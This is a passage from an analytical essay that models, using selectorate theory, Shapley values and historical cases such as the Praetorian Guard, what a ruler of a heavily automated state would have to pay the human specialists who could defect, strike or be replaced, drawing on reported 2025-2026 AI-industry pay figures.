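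In both versions, a defection always puts the rival in office. Real plots often fail, and the plotters may end up in prison. If defections in the 2002 model succeeded only half the time and otherwise left the defector with nothing, the price for 3,000 supporters out of 300,000 would drop from $101 billion to about $50 billion. It would drop further if failure also meant prison or death.

### When outside pay sets the price instead

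Another way to estimate the cost of the same 3,000 people is to use what they could earn in other jobs. If each could earn $5 million a year, matching that would cost the ruler $15 billion a year, about a seventh of the $101 billion that the political contest would cost her with proportional values.

The gap exists because employers and political rivals gain different things from the people they recruit. An employer won't pay an engineer more than the engineer's work is worth to the business. But a rival who wins over the last supporter he needs gains control of the whole state budget, so he can afford to give that supporter far more than they could earn by working.

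Outside pay therefore sets the price of a supporter who can only leave, while the rival's bid sets the price of one whose defection could change who rules. If a supporter could do either, the ruler has to beat the better offer. With square-root values and a selectorate of 300,000, the political price was $3.4 million each, less than the $5 million available in outside jobs. Supporters paid $3.4 million would turn down the rival but might leave for those jobs, so the ruler would have to pay $15 billion in total to keep them.

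In practice, only some of the 3,000 would have a say over who rules. Suppose 200 of them command the automated forces or control access to them, and the other 2,800 maintain equipment. The 2,800 would cost $14 billion at outside pay. With proportional values, the 200 would still cost about $100 billion, because the rival could divide his trillion dollars among fewer people. The ruler would pay about $114 billion in total, slightly more than if all 3,000 belonged to her coalition. With square-root values, the total would be about $24 billion.

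A ruler could reduce outside pay by forbidding specialists to emigrate, or by merging the country's AI companies so that specialists have only one possible employer. Neither measure does much about a rival inside her own government, because his offer doesn't depend on the job market.

### What employers paid AI staff in 2025 and 2026

The $5 million is an assumption, but companies have been bidding for AI staff, and their accounts give a rough idea of what such people cost.

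The largest reported offers came from Meta, Facebook's owner. According to Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that Meta was offering his staff $100 million bonuses, but said nobody had accepted so far. He had an interest in saying so, and his remark can't cover anyone who left later. Infobae also reports that pay for the most senior researchers has risen 50 percent since 2022 and in a few cases exceeds $10 million a year. At the discount factor used above, a one-off $100 million bonus is worth the same as an extra $10 million every year.

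Averages are much lower. OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025, and according to its filed accounts, their pay and shares averaged about $3.1 million each, up from $1.47 million the year before. This average includes salespeople and lobbyists, who probably earn less than researchers. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* notes that two-thirds of the sum is the accounting cost of shares, which staff can sell only when the company arranges a sale. For OpenAI as a whole, Kenh14's *Mức lương của CEO OpenAI thấp hơn nhiều nhân viên* gives an average share award of $1.5 million for about 4,000 employees in 2025. This press figure deserves more caution than the British accounts.

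Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose its costs before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 employees in the third quarter of that year, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That is about $322,000 each for three months, or $1.3 million at a yearly rate. TechRadar warns that the figure overstates ordinary pay, because it includes payroll taxes and benefits, and nearly two-thirds of it is shares.

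The figure is too low in another respect. Anthropic also promises employees shares that they receive only if they stay, in most cases for four years, and the company lists on the stock market. It did not start counting the cost of those shares until the listing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that at the end of June, $26.8 billion of the cost of these and other share awards had yet to be counted. That is about $5 million for each of the 5,300 people on the payroll in September, though it covers several years.

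Shares can also end up worth far more than the employer meant to pay if the company grows enormously after granting them. In 2024 Anthropic hired its finance chief, Krishna Rao, with options to buy 14 million shares at $1.30 each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the $83 listing price reported in The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), the full grant would be worth about $1.1 billion before tax, if Rao stayed until he had earned all of it.

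Some staff have already sold shares for cash. Current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors in October 2025, according to Dagens PS. Rahmoune's *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (2026) reports that the company itself then bought about $7 billion of shares from its staff in August 2026. At Anthropic, a sale in April 2026 came to about $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. These totals don't show how much any individual received.

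These costs vary widely as a share of revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, and it spent $4.8 billion, or nearly 15 percent of that, on personnel. The share was falling. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion, which makes that quarter's personnel cost about 10 percent of revenue. At OpenAI, share awards alone equaled 46 percent of revenue, according to Kenh14.

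Five million dollars a year looks high for an average employee but plausible for a select group. TechRadar puts Anthropic's annual revenue per employee at $6.6 million, compared with $3.2 million at Meta and $2.5 million at Google. If Anthropic paid everyone $5 million a year in cash, it would spend about three-quarters of its revenue on staff. Paying 3,000 people the British subsidiary's average of $3.1 million would cost $9.3 billion a year, and paying them $10 million each would cost $30 billion.

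### What pay can show about political loyalty

These figures are a reasonable guide to the cost of keeping specialists who are free to leave. They also give some support to the idea that the price depends on the best competing offer. Infobae attributes the jump in OpenAI's pay in 2025 to Meta's efforts to hire its researchers. A matching rise in the usefulness of their work doesn't explain the jump, but the rising value of OpenAI's shares may explain some of it.

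They are much weaker evidence of what a ruler's supporters would cost. Anthropic spent 10 percent of its third-quarter revenue on personnel, which matches the floor in the example with proportional values only by coincidence. The floor would have been 20 percent with a discount factor of 0.8, and Anthropic does not pay its staff to keep its chief executive in office.

Anthropic's employees have little formal say in how the company is governed. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect and remove most of the directors. The co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Employees also get special shares, but these carry votes only on a few limited questions. In selectorate theory's terms, the company depends on its employees far more for their work than for their votes.

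The size of the prize differs too, because a rival who wins over enough of a ruler's supporters takes over the ruler's revenue, while Meta does not take over OpenAI's revenue when it hires an OpenAI researcher. Anthropic takes in $6.6 million a year for each employee, while the rival in the earlier example has $333 million to offer each supporter he needs, about 50 times as much. Salary surveys can't show how people would respond to an offer of that size, because no employer can afford to make it to thousands of people.

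An employer's promises are also easier to believe. A researcher who moves to Meta has a contract that a court will enforce, while a general who helps a rival into power has only the rival's word. Changing jobs is legal too, whereas a ruler can imprison a supporter who tries to defect. For an offer of the same size, researchers should therefore be easier to tempt away than a ruler's supporters.

If Altman was right that nobody took the $100 million, his staff may have felt a personal attachment to the company, like affinity in the model. They may also have expected to make more money by staying. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in March 2026, according to Dagens PS, so employees with large holdings gained a great deal without moving. Pay figures can't separate the two motives. A ruler would need to know which one kept supporters loyal, because those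 who stayed for profit would leave for a better offer, while those who felt attached might refuse even a very large bid from a rival.

A ruler might copy employers by paying supporters later. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion at the end of June 2026, after subtracting what holders would have to pay to exercise them. Holders could already exercise about half. The other $48 billion depended on further conditions, and people who leave too early generally lose such options. A competing employer has to compensate recruits for what they give up, and a rival would likewise have to compensate supporters for the rewards the ruler was holding back.

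Delayed rewards keep supporters loyal only if they believe they will eventually be paid. Anthropic's employees can sue if the company withholds shares they have earned, but a ruler who controls the courts can cancel a delayed reward at will. Her supporters may therefore insist on being paid every year, and would then have less to lose by defecting.

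## When the workers cannot be replaced

A ruler who pays her supporters enough to turn down a rival can still be in trouble if the people who run her power stations stop working. They can do this even if they have no rival to back and don't want anyone else in office. The 2002 model doesn't include strikes, so it can't be used to estimate what she would have to pay to keep them working.

Setting W very high does not capture the problem. If the ruler needs 3,000 people and only 3,000 can do the job, W equals S, and in the model each of them costs the ruler almost nothing, when they ought to be extremely expensive.

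### Why needing everyone makes a ruler safe in the model

A ruler survives if she keeps W supporters or if her rival cannot find W backers. When W is more than about half of S, she can more easily deny the rival those backers than keep W supporters.

The ruler can block a rival by keeping S − W + 1 qualified people loyal, which leaves him one short of the W supporters he needs. If 3,300 people are qualified (S) and W is 3,000, 301 loyal people are enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this the blocking equilibrium. The rival's best offer is poor because he must divide his budget among 3,000 people, while she divides hers among 301.

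A higher W therefore makes the ruler's task easier by shrinking the group she has to pay. She spends less in total, and outsiders get fewer public goods. A larger selectorate has the opposite effects. Once W has passed half of S, members of the selectorate lose if it rises further, and they have enough influence over the ruler to resist. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suspect that this is why such systems are rare.

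Under the same assumptions as before, with revenue of $1 trillion a year and supporters who value money in proportion to the amount, a ruler pays $43 billion a year with a selectorate of 4,000 and $11 billion with a selectorate of 3,300. With a selectorate of exactly 3,000, she needs only one loyal supporter, who costs $33 million a year to keep, or about a thirty-thousandth of her revenue. These figures are again illustrations, not published results.

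If installing a rival takes a unanimous vote of 3,000 people, the ruler needs only one loyal member to block it. But if the 3,000 run a power grid and each does a job that nobody else can do, one loyal engineer can't keep it running once the others stop work.

### Removing a ruler without choosing another

The result depends on the rival having to assemble W backers of his own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare this requirement to a constructive vote of no confidence, under which the German parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor.

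The paper's appendix drops this requirement, so the ruler falls whenever fewer than W of her supporters stay. The blocking equilibrium then disappears. The ruler instead buys more supporters than she needs, which forces the rival to win over several of them at once.

The equation for this case gives very different sums. With a selectorate of 300,000 and W at 3,000, the ruler does best to pay about 32,000 supporters, at a total cost of $122 billion a year. With a selectorate of 6,000, she has to spend about $922 billion, nearly all her revenue. With 4,000, the cheapest coalition that would keep her safe costs more than three times her revenue, so she can't afford to stay in power. When the selectorate is 3,000 and every member must stay, the rival can offer his entire trillion dollars to one of them, and she would have to match that offer for all 3,000.

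Needing nearly everyone therefore protects the ruler under the constructive rule but topples her under the other. The constructive rule fits elections and parliaments, but it fits soldiers and engineers much less well, because they can bring down a government without agreeing on the next one.

Even without the rule, a rival has to pay for each defection, but the workers can strike without a rival. The ruler and the workers are then in a dispute over how to divide something they can only produce together, which economists analyze with bargaining theory.

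### What a refusal is worth

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project. If the participants arrive one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for whatever their arrival adds to the project's worth, then a person's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders.

Shapley and Shubik's *Ownership and the Production Function* (1967) analyses several forms of land ownership, including one in which a landlord owns a cornfield and landless peasants work it. Neither the land nor the peasants can produce anything alone. A ruler who controls automated industry is in much the same position as the landlord. She owns the machines, or has the legal right to tax them, but she needs specialists to keep them running.

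Suppose a ruler has three qualified workers, any two of whom can run everything, and the four arrive in random order. If the ruler arrives third or last, at least two workers are already there, so her arrival starts production and she gets credit for all the revenue. If she arrives first or second, she adds nothing and gets no credit. The two cases are equally likely, so her average credit is half the revenue. The three workers share the other half equally, which gives each a sixth of the total.

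The same reasoning works for any number. Let n be the number of qualified workers and k the number she needs, and suppose that output is zero with fewer than k workers and doesn't grow with more. She can arrive in any of n + 1 places, and in k of those places there are too few workers ahead of her. The workers' total share is therefore

k/(n + 1)

and the ruler keeps the rest. This formula follows from Shapley's landlord example once output depends on a minimum number of workers.

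The table applies it to a ruler who needs 3,000 people and has revenue of $1 trillion a year. The second column shows what she would pay under the 2002 model, with the constructive rule, if the same people could only vote for a rival. All the figures are illustrative.

| Qualified people | Cost if they can only back a rival | Workers' total if they can refuse to work | Average per qualified person |
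|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $33 million | $999.7 billion | $333 million |
| 3,300 | $11 billion | $909 billion | $275 million |
| 4,000 | $43 billion | $750 billion | $187 million |
| 6,000 | $182 billion | $500 billion | $83 million |
| 300,000 | $101 billion | $10 billion | $33,000 |

In the top row, the project needs the ruler as much as it needs each worker, so she gets the same $333 million as each of them. In the bottom row, the workers' refusal is worth only 1 percent of revenue, a tenth of what the ruler would pay to keep 3,000 supporters loyal against a rival. A strike is a bigger danger to the ruler than a rival if only a few thousand people are qualified, but a smaller one if she has plenty of qualified people to choose from.

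The formula assumes that a strike would stop all revenue. If a strike would close only the factories that bring in a fifth of the revenue, the shares apply to $200 billion instead of $1 trillion.

It is hard to say how far to trust these shares, because the Shapley value is a benchmark and real bargaining can end elsewhere. Shapley presents the value as an unbiased measure of what each person can expect to add to a group formed at random. He calls it the only solution that meets a few simple conditions, such as treating identical people identically and dividing up the whole proceeds. Under pure competition, however, a worker earns only what the last worker adds to output. With 3,001 qualified people for 3,000 jobs, the last one adds nothing, so pay would fall to zero. The Shapley value would still give the workers together more than 99 percent of the proceeds.

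Shapley explains the gap with another example, in which some traders own left-handed gloves, others own right-handed ones, and only a pair is worth money. If there is one right-handed glove too many, competition makes all the right-handed gloves worthless. But their owners could agree that two of them will leave the market, with or without compensation, which would create a surplus of left-handed gloves instead. Similarly, the 3,001 workers could pay one of them to retire. If the ruler can prevent such deals, competition is the better guide; otherwise, the Shapley value is.

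Stole and Zwiebel (1996), in *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts*, give a reason why actual pay might come close to these shares. They study a firm whose contracts bind no one, so the firm and its employees can renegotiate wages at any time. They show that the firm's profit is then both a weighted average of the profits of a firm that does not bargain and a generalised form of the Shapley value, though economists have since disputed the exact result. A ruler who stands above the courts is in the same position, because her specialists can't sue her for breaking a contract and she can't rely on one to keep them at work during a crisis.

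### One union or several

In the table, every worker bargains alone. If all n workers bargain through one union, only two parties remain, and neither can produce anything without the other. Each arrives last half the time, so the union gets half the revenue, $500 billion, whether it has 3,000 members or 300,000.

A union would raise the share of 300,000 individually replaceable workers from 1 percent to 50 percent. It would halve the share of 3,000 workers who are all indispensable, because they would trade 3,000 separate vetoes for one. The dividing line is about 6,000 workers, where a union would leave their share unchanged.

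Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, found the same pattern with a firm and two groups of workers. The groups organise jointly when they can do each other's work and separately when their work is complementary. In the AI scenario, the ruler might need two unions, one of the crews who run the power grid and one of the specialists who secure the military networks. Each of the three indispensable parties would then get a third, so the workers together would get two-thirds. With nine such unions, they would get 90 percent.

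A ruler's attitude to unions should therefore depend on how many people she has trained. If replacements are plentiful, she has good reason to ban unions. If nobody can be spared, she would rather sign one agreement with a single national union, and the workers may prefer that too, even though their share is smaller. When each of 3,000 workers can veto a deal, each gains by signing last and asking for more than the others received, so they may never reach an agreement.

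Even workers who can't form a union must refuse in sufficient numbers to stop production. If the ruler needs k of n workers, n − k + 1 must refuse. When k is 3,000, that is one person if n is 3,000, 301 if it is 3,300, and 297,001 if it is 300,000. A ruler needs the same number of loyal supporters in the blocking equilibrium. For example, if 3,000 out of 3,300 people must agree to remove her, 301 can keep her in office.

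### How long the ruler can wait

Any worker can eventually be replaced. If the ruler can find substitutes in six months, a strike can deprive her of at most six months' revenue, and any supplies she has stored reduce that loss. Suppose she has enough fuel, spare parts and cash for four months. A strike would then cost her two months' revenue, about $167 billion. If she split this sum evenly with a union, she would pay about $83 billion once, instead of $500 billion every year. With a six-month stockpile, she would not have to pay the workers more than their usual wages.

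The substitute may be a newly trained person or a machine. Training an engineer takes years, but a ruler who expects trouble can start early and disguise the training as an ordinary education programme. A machine might take much less time. Forethought expects an advanced AI system to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. But someone still has to build the robot, test it, and trust it to run a power station.

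*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) shows that employers first automate jobs with high rents, where rent means pay above what the worker could earn elsewhere. An engineer who collects $333 million a year and could earn $5 million in another job receives $328 million in rent. A ruler could spend billions of dollars replacing that engineer and recover the money within a couple of decades, and she would recover it sooner if the engineer demanded more pay.

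She might also use force. Shapley's basic method does not cover this, since it works only if threats do little harm to the people who make them. For other cases, he refers to a modified version by John Harsanyi. The ruler's threat would harm her, because an engineer in prison cannot run the grid. She can reduce this harm by keeping her prisoners at work. The Soviet Union had prison design bureaus, and the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev led the design of a successful bomber in one of them before his release in 1941.

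That case shows that a state can force even very scarce specialists to do excellent work. But a bomber is easier to check than a repair to a complex computer system, because a test pilot can find out whether the bomber flies. An engineer who deliberately leaves a weakness in the system can later claim it was an accident, and perhaps only another engineer with the same skills could tell the difference. AI systems that review the work would make coercion more effective, provided that the people under suspicion do not also maintain the reviewing systems.

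### Pay in the last jobs that people still do

Economists have reached seemingly contradictory conclusions about the last human jobs. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) finds that workers' income can rise while machines take over part of their work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) predicts that labour's share of income will fall to zero.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used the name "O-ring" for production in which one bad part can ruin everything else. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. A blog post by aleximas, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook, for whom following most of the steps of a recipe is not enough.

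In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the quality of a job's output is the product of the quality of each task. In an invented example, a job has ten tasks, each done at 90 percent quality, so the overall quality is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. If machines take over nine of the tasks and do them at 99 percent, overall quality rises to 82 percent, even if the worker does the remaining task no better than before. Improving that last task from 90 to 99 percent now adds about 8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 before automation. The worker also has more time for it, because their hours are fixed and machines do the other nine tasks.

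The few thousand people whom a nearly automated state still needs therefore become more valuable as the machines improve. They can also do more damage, since a single task done at zero quality reduces the whole output to zero. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other, the usual measures of exposure to AI, which add up the risks of separate tasks, overstate how many workers will lose their jobs.

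Restrepo looks further ahead, to an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power grows, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. Wages then approach the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce what a person does. If running a machine that could replace an engineer costs $50,000 a year, the engineer cannot negotiate a salary much above that.

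The two results describe different stages. Pay in the last jobs can rise while the bottleneck lasts and then fall once a machine can do the work, and specialists who look ahead will expect the fall. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) point out in *Discussion* that Restrepo's predictions apply to a world with abundant computing power. If computing power were scarce, a ruler might still find it cheaper to pay a person than to take machines away from other work, and the high-paid stage could last longer.

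Neither model includes politics. In both, wages are set in an economy where employers want output, but a ruler may also want to be certain that nobody can stop her. If a machine couldn't refuse orders, she might choose it over an engineer even if it cost more and did the work worse.

### People who will not sell

The analysis so far assumes that every worker would help a ruler keep power if paid enough. A few people probably wouldn't, and their effect depends heavily on how many spare workers she has. Suppose one specialist in a thousand would refuse whatever she offered. If she needs all 3,000 of her specialists, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one would refuse. If she has 3,300, she can expect three or four refusals, but it would take 301 to stop the work. A reserve of 10 percent barely reduces what the workers can charge according to the Shapley value, but it almost eliminates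 the danger from people who refuse on principle.

Staff at AI companies have partly tested this. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their employers to refuse the American military permission to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. At about the same time, OpenAI reached an agreement with the military that it said contained similar limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March, objecting that the company had rushed the agreement without defining the safeguards, but the agreement went ahead.

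An earlier letter had much more effect. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. The board could not hope to replace that many people. Only a small fraction of the staff at two companies signed the 2026 letter, and one of those companies employs well over 100,000 people.

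The 2023 letter is weak evidence of principle, however. Employees had been expecting to sell shares at a high price, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, so they had reason to sign out of both loyalty and self-interest. A resignation like Kalinowski's is better evidence, because it usually costs the person money. But a specialist who resigns can no longer refuse a later order, and leaves behind colleagues who are more willing to carry it out. If the most principled people leave one at a time over several years, a ruler could end up with a compliant workforce without dismissing anyone.

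### The price of the Praetorian Guard

No record exists of what a ruler has paid people who could switch off an automated state. Bodyguards are probably the closest historical parallel, since a ruler cannot do without them and they can kill her. In *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), the political scientists R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev analyse the general problem that armed forces strong enough to protect a government are also strong enough to overthrow it.

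The emperors of Rome had several thousand such men, the Praetorian Guard, and ancient historians recorded what some emperors gave or promised them on coming to power. The guards put Claudius on the throne in AD 41, after their officers had killed Caligula, and Suetonius writes that Claudius was the first Caesar to buy the soldiers' loyalty. The later figures come mainly from Plutarch, from Cassius Dio, who was a senator in Rome in 193, and from the much less reliable *Historia Augusta*.

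Tacitus gives a guardsman's pay as two denarii a day, or about 2,900 sesterces a year. The emperor Domitian later raised soldiers' pay by a third. The fourth column converts each payment into years of pay at these rates, on the assumption that the guards received Domitian's increase.

| Year | Emperor | Sesterces per guardsman | Years of pay | Time in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Claudius | 15,000 | 5 | Nearly 14 years |
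| 54 | Nero | 15,000 | 5 | Nearly 14 years |
| 68 | Galba (promised in his name, never paid) | 30,000 | 10 | 7 months |
| 161 | Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus | 20,000 | 5 | 19 years (Marcus) |
| 193 | Pertinax | 12,000 | 3 | 87 days |
| 193 | Didius Julianus | 25,000 | 6 | 66 days |

The guards abandoned Nero after one of their commanders promised them 30,000 sesterces each in Galba's name. Galba refused to pay, saying he chose his soldiers and did not buy them. His rival Otho won over some of the guards, and they murdered Galba in January 69.

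In March 193 a group of guards killed Pertinax without having a successor in mind, which the constructive rule in the 2002 model would not allow. They then sold the throne to the higher of two bidders. Pertinax's father-in-law, Sulpicianus, bid from inside their camp, while Didius Julianus shouted his offers from outside the wall. According to Dio, Sulpicianus had reached 20,000 sesterces per man when Julianus raised the price by 5,000 in a single bid and won.

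The Praetorian Guard could kill any emperor, so the Shapley formula for indispensable workers predicts that they would get almost everything the empire had. They actually received about five years' pay at the start of a reign, and that amount hardly changed in 120 years. Even when the guards auctioned the throne in 193, the winning bid was only a quarter higher than what Marcus Aurelius had given them.

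The probable reason is that they were indispensable only until another army could reach Rome. The empire had several hundred thousand other soldiers, and many of them would have been glad to serve in the city. Septimius Severus, who commanded legions on the Danube, heard of the auction and marched on Rome, and Julianus was dead about two months after buying the throne. Severus summoned the guards to a parade without their weapons, dismissed all of them, and replaced them with his own legionaries.

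Money also seems to have bought less loyalty than the emperors hoped. Of the emperors in the table who paid the guards, Pertinax gave the least, but according to Dio the guards also hated the discipline he imposed, so we cannot tell how much a larger sum would have helped. Six reigns are far too few to show what price would have been enough. The surviving accounts also come from writers who were mostly contemptuous of the soldiers, and they record payments at the start of a reign better than later favours.

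How the emperors housed the guards may have mattered as much as the money. Augustus kept only three cohorts, or battalions, in Rome and stationed the others in nearby towns. Under his successor, Tiberius, the commander Sejanus brought them together in a single camp, eighteen years before they chose an emperor. According to Tacitus, Sejanus wanted the guards to receive their orders at the same moment and gain confidence from seeing their own numbers.

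A ruler whose army consists of machines would face the same dilemma with the specialists who protect those machines from hackers, because the specialists could also let hackers in. The dilemma is milder when they all face a dangerous foreign enemy, since specialists who overthrew her would have to deal with that enemy themselves. She could also divide access among several teams, as Augustus divided the guard, and require all of them to approve any large operation. No single team could then hand the army to a rival, but any team could block an operation and demand payment for its approval.

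## Why a coalition that expects to shrink costs more

In the 2002 model, a supporter who stays loyal keeps a place in the winning coalition for as long as the ruler holds office. Her rival can't promise this, so she can keep supporters while paying them much less than he offers. But suppose she needs 3,000 people this year, is automating their work, and expects to need only 300 of them in a few years. Nine out of ten will then lose their places, however loyal they are. If they know this, her promise is worth much less to them.

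### What an uncertain place costs

Let q be the chance that the ruler will still need and pay a supporter in later years, and let r be the same chance under the rival. The 2002 model sets q at 1 and r at W/S. As in the earlier calculations, suppose that supporters receive only private rewards and value twice the money twice as much.

A loyal supporter gets a share of m, the ruler's spending on her coalition, this year, and has a chance q of getting the same in every later year. A defector gets a share of the rival's whole revenue R once, and has a chance r of the later payments. All the later years together are worth δ/(1 − δ) times one year's payment, or nine times if the discount factor δ is 0.9. The ruler has to make loyalty worth as much as defection:

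m + q · m · δ/(1 − δ) = R + r · m · δ/(1 − δ)

Solving for m gives her price as a share of revenue:

m/R = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δ(q − r))

Her advantage over the rival therefore depends on the gap between q and r. Automation lowers both, because the rival would take over the same machines. If the ruler needs 3,000 supporters out of a selectorate of 300,000, r is 1 percent of q. The table shows what happens as q falls, with revenue of $1 trillion a year and δ at 0.9. The figures are illustrative calculations from the formula, not published results.

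| Chance that the ruler still needs a supporter (q) | Share of revenue | Cost per year | Per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $101 billion | $34 million |
| 0.5 | 18% | $183 billion | $61 million |
| 0.2 | 36% | $359 billion | $120 million |
| 0 | 100% | $1 trillion | $333 million |

Supporters in the bottom row have no future under either leader. They back whoever pays more this year, so the ruler has to match the rival's entire budget. When supporters have a 50 percent chance of becoming redundant, the price of loyalty is about 18 percent. That is about the same as when supporters were secure but the ruler had lost nearly all her spare candidates, leaving a selectorate of only 6,000.

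The yearly price rises tenfold from the top row to the bottom, but the total supporters expect to receive is about $1 trillion in every row, once each later payment is discounted and multiplied by the chance of getting it. That is the amount the rival offers immediately. Supporters who expect a short career want the same sum sooner. In this model, then, a ruler saves money by making her supporters redundant only if they don't see it coming.

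The formula has a single redundancy draw after the first year, and anyone who survives it is safe for good. A risk that returns every year may be more realistic. If supporters have a 10 percent chance of losing their place each year, the risk reduces the value of future payments just as impatience does, so a payment next year is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, of one today. The price is then 19 percent of revenue. With a yearly risk of 20 percent, it is 28 percent.

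A more important simplification is the assumption that each survivor's pay stays the same. But by the earlier calculations, a ruler who went from 3,000 supporters to 300 would have to raise each survivor's pay from $34 million to $334 million a year. A supporter with a one in ten chance of surviving would then expect as much on average as before, and might not ask for anything extra now.

That reasoning only works for supporters who don't mind gambling. If they value money by its square root, a one-in-ten chance of ten times the money is worth about a third as much to them as the original amount for certain. The reasoning also assumes that someone remains in the coalition to receive the larger payments. If the ruler, like Forethought's fictional official, ends up with machines that obey her alone, nobody receives them, and the bottom row of the table applies to everyone.

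### When supporters trust the ruler no more than the rival

Supporters can also doubt their future for reasons other than automation. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, starts from purges. Stalin, Mao, Idi Amin and Saddam Hussein all turned on people close to them, which can't happen in a model where supporters keep their places permanently. Rivalry among supporters can also make their places insecure. In Ethiopia in the 1970s, factions fought within the ruling council, the Derg, and nearly all its chief founders had fallen victim to the fighting by the end of the decade.

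Zeilberger compares two extreme cases. In one, as in the original model, supporters are sure of the ruler and unsure of the rival. In the other, they are equally unsure of both, so q equals r and the ruler has to match the rival's full offer.

The paper's numerical example has 300 supporters in a selectorate of 10,000. When supporters are sure of the ruler, she keeps 20,780 units of revenue for herself, about a fifth of the total. When they are equally unsure of both leaders, she keeps nothing. Each supporter's private reward rises from 43 to 52 units and public goods rise from 352 to 602. (The paper gives the discount factor as 0.55 and the tax rate as 0.5, but its results add up only if the two are swapped.)

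Zeilberger argues that real cases should fall between these extremes, because supporters can study even an erratic ruler's record, while a rival has none. The effect also fades as the coalition grows. The paper includes no statistical test, and Zeilberger concedes that the rule of Stalin or Amin appears to contradict the predicted rise in public goods.

The evidence about rulers who fall ill is better. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2018) gives the ruler and the rival separate chances of keeping a supporter, as the formula above does. A dead ruler can't pay supporters, so a dying ruler's promises are worth little more than a rival's. Suppose the ruler has an even chance of living to the next period, and a supporter has one chance in a hundred of a place under any successor. The supporter's chance of a lasting place is then 0.505 if loyal and 0.01 after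 defecting. The gap of 0.495 is the same as in the second row of the table, so she would also have to pay 18 percent of revenue.

To test the idea, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith went through the obituaries of 1,048 leaders who had died within ten years of leaving office. They attributed 446 of the deaths to chronic illnesses, such as cancer, that close supporters would probably have noticed, and 122 to acute illnesses that nobody could have foreseen. The expectation that a ruler would soon die made overthrow much more likely, especially where the coalition was small. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith mention the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos in 1986, both chronically ill, whose supporters may have stood by while crowds brought them down.

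Economic growth improved under sick rulers, which counts against the simpler explanation that they govern badly. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith take this as a sign that these rulers were spending more to keep their supporters, but it is a rather indirect test of the price of loyalty. They also had to infer from the cause of death who knew about an illness at the time.

The difference between chronic and acute illness probably carries over to automation, even though a dying ruler gets weaker and a ruler who automates her army gets stronger. Supporters who watch machines take over their colleagues' jobs for five years have time to demand more for their loyalty or look for a rival to back. If a new system can replace them all within a month, they may still be as loyal as ever the day before it arrives.

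In an ordinary dictatorship, supporters become more secure with time. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) models a new ruler who gradually finds out which supporters she dislikes and replaces them. Fidel Castro dropped two of his 21 original ministers in 1959 and four more in 1960. Supporters who remain after many years can be fairly sure of staying, so the ruler can pay them less. In the paper's data from 165 countries between 1970 and 2019, leaders do provide fewer benefits the longer they stay in power. The effect is small compared with the differences between political systems, and private rewards are measured by experts' ratings of public corruption, which are weak evidence of what any particular supporter received.

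Automation could reverse this pattern. A ruler who has held power for twenty years may know and like everyone in her coalition, but each year she comes closer to not needing them. Her trust in them makes q higher than it would be under a stranger, but it can't keep q at 1 if she has no use for their work or support.

### Would the members let it shrink?

Supporters might try to stop the coalition from shrinking instead of charging the ruler for the risk. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) ask when members of a ruling group are safe from each other if no law or contract binds them. In their model, each member has some power, such as guns. Any part of the group that holds more than half of the group's total power can throw out the rest and share the spoils among fewer people.

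Their example has three members with power 3, 4 and 5. Any two could throw out the third, but the stronger of the two would then throw out the weaker. The member with power 3 would be the weaker in any pair, and so refuses to join a purge. The member with power 4 would be safe only with that member, and so refuses to join the member with power 5. All three stay because any purge would need the support of someone who would be thrown out next.

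If a fourth member with power 10 joins, the other three have a combined power of 12, more than half the total of 22. They also know they will be safe from each other afterwards, so they throw out the strongest member. A newcomer with power 13 could throw out all of them. A ruler who gains power through automation may have to pass through the same range, where she is strong enough to frighten her supporters but too weak to defeat them together.

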